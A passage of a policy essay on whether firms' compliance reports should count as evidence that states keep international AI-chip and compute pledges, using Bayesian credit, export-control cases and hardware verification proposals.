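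### Whether the government would notice and punish

BIS checks so few exports that it would probably miss many violations by American firms. When a country punishes no firms, outsiders also can't tell whether the firms are complying or officials aren't checking closely.

A government can answer this doubt by publicly punishing its own important companies. BIS annoyed a major American exporter when it fined Applied Materials $252 million. A government that only wanted to look strict would have had little reason to do that, so the fine is probably better evidence about American enforcement than another clean report would have been. The fine also revealed a violation that had gone unpunished for about four years, so a foreign government should become less confident in past American enforcement and somewhat more confident in future enforcement.

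### Confirming the facts without the government's word

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods of checking a state's compliance by how much they need that state's cooperation. Satellites and spies need none, inspectors need permission to enter, and some hardware methods need the state to accept special equipment in its data centres.

Verification methods that need no permission reveal the least about what computers are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that these methods can show the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computing. According to *The Closing Window*, world leaders are unlikely to accept more intrusive verification today.

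Some pledges are too vague for outsiders to verify. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how their understanding will work. Until the governments say which decisions it covers and what a human has to do, no company's compliance could count toward it.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons as a partial precedent, and Harack and colleagues say that better ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. They estimate that states could verify rules on data centre computing after about five years of serious effort, but can't do so yet. For now, outsiders can't independently confirm everything for most AI pledges, so a firm's compliance can't be treated as equivalent to its state's, though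 it may still be some evidence.

### The case for full credit

The best defence of giving a state full credit for a firm's compliance is that a state can act only through others. When a customs officer stops a shipment, people say that the state stopped it, even though the officer has private interests and might take a bribe. A company with a legal duty to stop the same shipment may differ from the officer only in degree. If its government has passed a clear law, funded a supervisor and punished violations, it is hard to say what more the government should have done. Refusing credit would also discourage poorer governments from delegating enforcement, which may be their only way to enforce a rule.

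This is a good argument for holding a government responsible for what its firms do, but it doesn't give much reason to believe the firms' reports. If an Nvidia server reached Shenzhen, Washington may have to answer for it regardless of what Nvidia knew. Deciding who is responsible still doesn't show whether the server is there.

### The case for requiring independent verification

The opposite rule gives no credit until someone independent has checked the firm's compliance. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, supports at least part of this view, since it says developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) warns that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion, and draws a comparison with payroll tax, which employers withhold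 from wages and tax authorities then audit.

A firm's own clean report should earn its state no credit, because a dishonest firm can write one as easily as an honest firm can. Withholding credit also gives governments a reason to let inspectors in, and it suits rival states, which stand to lose most from misplaced trust. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. A clean report from Alibaba would do little to resolve that doubt.

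But the rule discards useful evidence. It treats a country whose cloud providers check their customers the same as one whose providers never ask for a name. It also depends on a line between independent and dependent checks that isn't always clear. The auditors in Gujarat, for instance, were outsiders, but the plants chose and paid them. Most independent checks also start from the firm's own records, so a government that ignored those records would often have little to check.

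### Credit in proportion to the evidence

A third rule is to ask how much more likely a clean report would be if the state were keeping its pledge than if it were breaking it. Bayes' rule then gives the change in an observer's confidence:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of a clean report if the state is keeping the pledge ÷ chance if it is breaking it)

Suppose an observer is 70 percent confident that a state is keeping its pledge, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that the firm would report no violations in 98 percent of cases where the state was keeping the pledge and in 80 percent of cases where the state was breaking it. A clean report then multiplies the odds by 98 ÷ 80, or 1.225. This raises them to about 2.9 to 1, and the observer's confidence rises from 70 to 74 percent.

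If independent checks cut the chance of a clean report during a violation from 80 to 10 percent, the ratio rises to 9.8 and confidence rises to 96 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation shows that a clean report is weak evidence of compliance if the firm would probably have sent one even during a violation.

| Confidence before the report | After a clean report from the firm alone | After a clean report with independent checks |
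|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 70% | 74% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

The other two rules are extreme cases of this one, and they rest on assumptions that don't fit most firms. Giving full credit assumes that a firm would never send a clean report if its state were breaking the pledge, so a clean report raises confidence to 100 percent. Giving no credit assumes that a clean report is equally likely whether or not the state is breaking the pledge, so confidence stays at 70 percent.

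An audit of the firm alone might not get the figure down to 10 percent. Suppose half of all violations happen where the firm can't see them, so it honestly reports nothing. In the other half, it misses or conceals the violation 60 percent of the time. Together these give the 80 percent figure. A perfect auditor could catch every violation in the half the firm can see, but the firm would still send a clean report for 50 percent of all violations, and the observer's confidence would reach only 82 percent unless somebody also looked outside the firm.

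Ten clean yearly reports from the same firm may be little better as evidence than one. A firm that can't detect a hidden data centre this year probably won't detect it next year, and a firm that has agreed to lie once will probably lie again. If the observer treated the ten reports as independent, the formula would raise confidence from 70 to 95 percent, which is too much.

The formula could also discourage honest reporting if observers applied it carelessly. If an observer had only the firm's report, an admitted violation would cut the observer's confidence from 70 to 19 percent, a much larger change than a clean report would produce. That drop makes sense if the admission means the state itself was cheating. But if the firm caught one dishonest customer and the state punished that customer, the admission is evidence that enforcement works. Observers need to distinguish between these cases,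 or firms will stop reporting violations.

### How much confidence is enough

How confident a government needs to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If staying in an agreement that a rival is breaking would cost it r times as much as leaving one that the rival is keeping, it should stay only if its confidence is above:

r ÷ (r + 1)

The government needs about 67 percent confidence to stay if r is 2, and 90 percent if r is 9. The observer who began at 70 percent would stay in the first case and leave in the second, with or without the firm's own report. That report would change the decision only if the required confidence were between 70 and 74 percent, while the independently checked report would change it at any level between 70 and 96 percent.

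Limits on chip sales are probably closer to the first case, because a few hundred smuggled chips do limited harm. A ban on very dangerous training runs is closer to the second case or beyond it, since one violation could defeat the ban's purpose.

This rule makes governments write down their estimates, so others can ask why a government assumes, for example, that Huawei would lie in 95 percent of violations and Microsoft in only 20 percent. The obvious objection is that governments will make up the numbers, favouring allies over rivals and overstating their confidence, but they make the same judgements when they don't write the numbers down.

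Proportional credit is therefore the best of the three rules for deciding what to believe. A government may still do better to insist on independent verification when it negotiates a high-stakes agreement, because a rival that expects partial credit for its firms' reports may offer only those reports.

### When the firm obeys but its customers' customers do not

*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia did not block sales to Megaspeed until 2025, and nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the export rules. Even if investigators prove that chips reached China, Nvidia could still have complied with those rules.

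How much Nvidia's compliance should count depends on what the United States promised. It is strong evidence that the country is keeping a promise to make chip sellers screen their buyers, but weak evidence that it is keeping a promise to keep the chips out of China, because chips can still get there through later owners. Governments are tempted to promise to keep chips out of a country and then cite sellers' screening as evidence that they have done so.

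Full credit is wrong here because smuggled chips would count as consistent with the pledge as long as Nvidia had followed the rules. Proportional credit lets an observer count Nvidia's record and then ask for evidence about the last known owner. Harack and colleagues consider misuse after delivery the main obstacle to agreements in which one state supplies another with AI chips, and they expect only modest improvement in the next few years.

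### When the state licenses the sale or relaxes the rule

Suppose a chipmaker suspects that a Chinese buyer will pass its H200s to the military. It tells BIS, which grants the licence anyway. If the chipmaker sells, it has complied, but the sale is evidence that the government has weakened its pledge. If it refuses, the government deserves no credit for keeping the chips from that buyer, because it didn't require the refusal.

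The same problem arises when the policy changes, as it did when BIS eased its H200 rule, because a firm can comply just as well with a weaker rule. Any objections from the chipmaker would be much more informative than its compliance. BIS could publish them along with its reasons for overruling them, though companies might then hesitate to put their doubts in writing.

If a government openly tells firms to relax their compliance, as BIS did when it suspended its ownership rule in November 2025, other governments can read the order and lower their estimates of the chance that the state is keeping its pledge. A secret order is far more harmful because the firm keeps sending clean reports. In the calculation, the chance of a clean report during a violation would rise to about 98 percent, the same as when the state is keeping its pledge, so a clean report would no longer help other governments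 tell which is happening.

A government could also secretly order every provider in the country to relax its checks at once. Reports from ten companies would then be no better than a report from one, even if the companies were rivals. A provider could promise to announce such an order, but its government could forbid the announcement. Monitoring equipment that sent its readings straight to foreign inspectors would be better protection, because the inspectors would notice if somebody switched it off.

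### An American cloud in Malaysia or the Gulf

Suppose Malaysia promised other countries that no data centre on its soil would train a model above some limit, and Amazon ran the largest data centre there. Amazon's report might be better evidence than a local company's, because the Malaysian government would find it harder to make Amazon lie. But Amazon's senior managers and most of its assets are in the United States, so the government would also find it harder to make Amazon tell the truth, even though it could cut off the data centre's electricity or withdraw its permits.

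American law would probably come first if the two governments disagreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around American restrictions. When an American provider in Johor turns away a Chinese customer because of this rule, it helps keep an American pledge.

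One test of whether Malaysia deserves any credit is whether the provider would still refuse the customer if the United States dropped its rule. It might, if Malaysia has its own law, inspects the site and has shown that it will punish foreign companies. Malaysia has added very little if it has only welcomed a company that was already following US rules.

Gulf states give their main assurance to Washington. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, American officials can question the company directly and punish it at home, so they need less help from the Emirati government to learn what happens there. But they shouldn't count Microsoft's report twice, once as evidence of American enforcement and again as evidence that the Emirates are keeping their pledge. The Emirati assurance matters more at sites run by G42, where Washington has less direct power over the operator.

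Other governments may disagree about how much to trust the same report. Britain might trust Amazon's figures from Malaysia because it trusts American courts and regulators. China would probably assume that Washington could order Amazon to change the figures. A host country that relies on an American provider may therefore gain credit with American allies but none with China. The host country could invite Chinese inspectors, but Amazon would have good reason to keep them away from its customers' data, and the US government would very likely support Amazon.

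### A Chinese pledge that rests on Huawei or Alibaba

Suppose China promised to limit AI training and relied on Alibaba and Huawei, which both run large clouds, to enforce the limit. China might have a stronger case than the United States in one respect, because its government has great power over its companies and could punish them quickly. But American officials would doubt that the government wanted to punish them, and would probably treat anything Huawei reported as a statement from the Chinese government.

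Independent checks on a firm's reports matter more when a rival trusts the firm less. An American observer might start out 30 percent confident that China is keeping its pledge and assume that Huawei would send a clean report in 95 percent of violations. A clean report would then raise the observer's confidence only to about 31 percent. If independent checks cut the 95 percent to 10 percent, a clean report would raise it to 81 percent.

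Inspectors can work with institutions that are not independent of the Chinese state. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, accepts that Chinese regulators often lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. It argues that competence, transparency and oversight are more realistic goals than independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside bodies within Party-led ministries. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because China largely chooses which sites to offer for inspection.

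Chinese officials can make much the same complaint about American companies. Washington takes a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, and President Trump helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back. A treaty that relied on Nvidia and Amazon to police everyone else would probably look to Beijing like another version of the export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that adversaries will criticise a US-led AI partnership in those terms.

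A fair rule would be for each side to treat reports from the other's firms as declarations by the other government. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they start from a state's own accounts and then check them. A declaration from an untrusted firm is still useful because inspectors can prove it false. If Alibaba declared 40 large computing jobs and inspectors found a forty-first, the Chinese government would have a specific omission to explain.

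### Inspectors, customer checks and the other tools in treaty proposals

Researchers who design AI treaties seldom rely on cloud providers to judge their own customers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, which included these methods among others:

| Method | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections on demand at suspicious sites | 6 |
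| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Reports of computing use | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Customer screening by cloud providers | 2 |

Firms would still supply much of the information for the chip registers and the reports of computing use, and the designers mostly want records that somebody else can check. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether the methods were technically feasible, so the popularity of inspectors in these designs doesn't mean that governments would admit them.

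The draft treaty on superintelligence relies least on trust between rivals. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies, in addition to a shared technical body. Any member could request an inspection of any site in another member's territory to settle a question about compliance. The two governments would not have to believe each other's companies, but they would have to let each other's inspectors into their own.

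### Checking a data centre without trusting its operator

Inspectors could count Alibaba's chips, but to learn what the chips were doing they might need data that neither Alibaba nor its government would show them. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this:

1. Experts from both countries inspect the hardware in Alibaba's data centre, and sensors then watch for tampering.
2. As the chips work, the equipment produces a short code for each batch of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anybody changed the data later.
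3. The foreign government receives the codes, and Alibaba keeps the data.
4. Alibaba later sends the encrypted data to a second data centre in a neutral country, which both sides have also inspected.
5. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and delete the data. Both governments see the result.

The Americans would need Alibaba's cooperation but would no longer have to take its word. If the two sides couldn't agree on equipment they both trusted, each could install its own to record the same codes, and a neutral country could add a third set. Any mismatch between the records would alert all of them. Harack and colleagues say no existing system does all this, although existing hardware could probably come close.

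Trust in the chipmaker is a separate problem. Many proposals rely on security features inside the chip, but China may not trust features that Nvidia designed, and the United States may not trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach. Using external devices that both sides have examined would partly avoid this problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that computes a code for everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. Neither side needs to trust a processor the other made. The paper estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team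 of engineers for a few months.

An inspector would check only a random sample of the codes. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance that k checks will find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in 1,000, however many records there are. If the operator falsified only one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 27 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret operation than a few stolen files.

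The device would also leave gaps. It monitors what enters and leaves the data centre, so it makes secret results hard to take out but doesn't directly prevent secret work inside. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had installed another cable or a radio link. The design also doesn't cover data centres that a government never declared, so a perfect record from every declared site could still leave an observer unsure whether the country was keeping its pledge.

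None of this is ready to replace trust in firms. Ansari finds that the hardware methods most useful for treaties are also the least developed. He cites an estimate that security features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. He thinks no equipment can resist a determined state forever, so a realistic goal is equipment that reveals tampering. Nuclear inspectors use seals for the same purpose.

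Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun some preparation together. In their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider verification through oversight, technical proofs and special infrastructure. They want the two countries to develop the technology in ways both can trust, and say that finding acceptable arrangements will require work with public authorities and industry.

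Companies may have a commercial reason to help with verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used exported chips, it might be able to replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American chipmakers could sell more. Nvidia would then gain sales by making it easier for outsiders to check how its customers use its chips.
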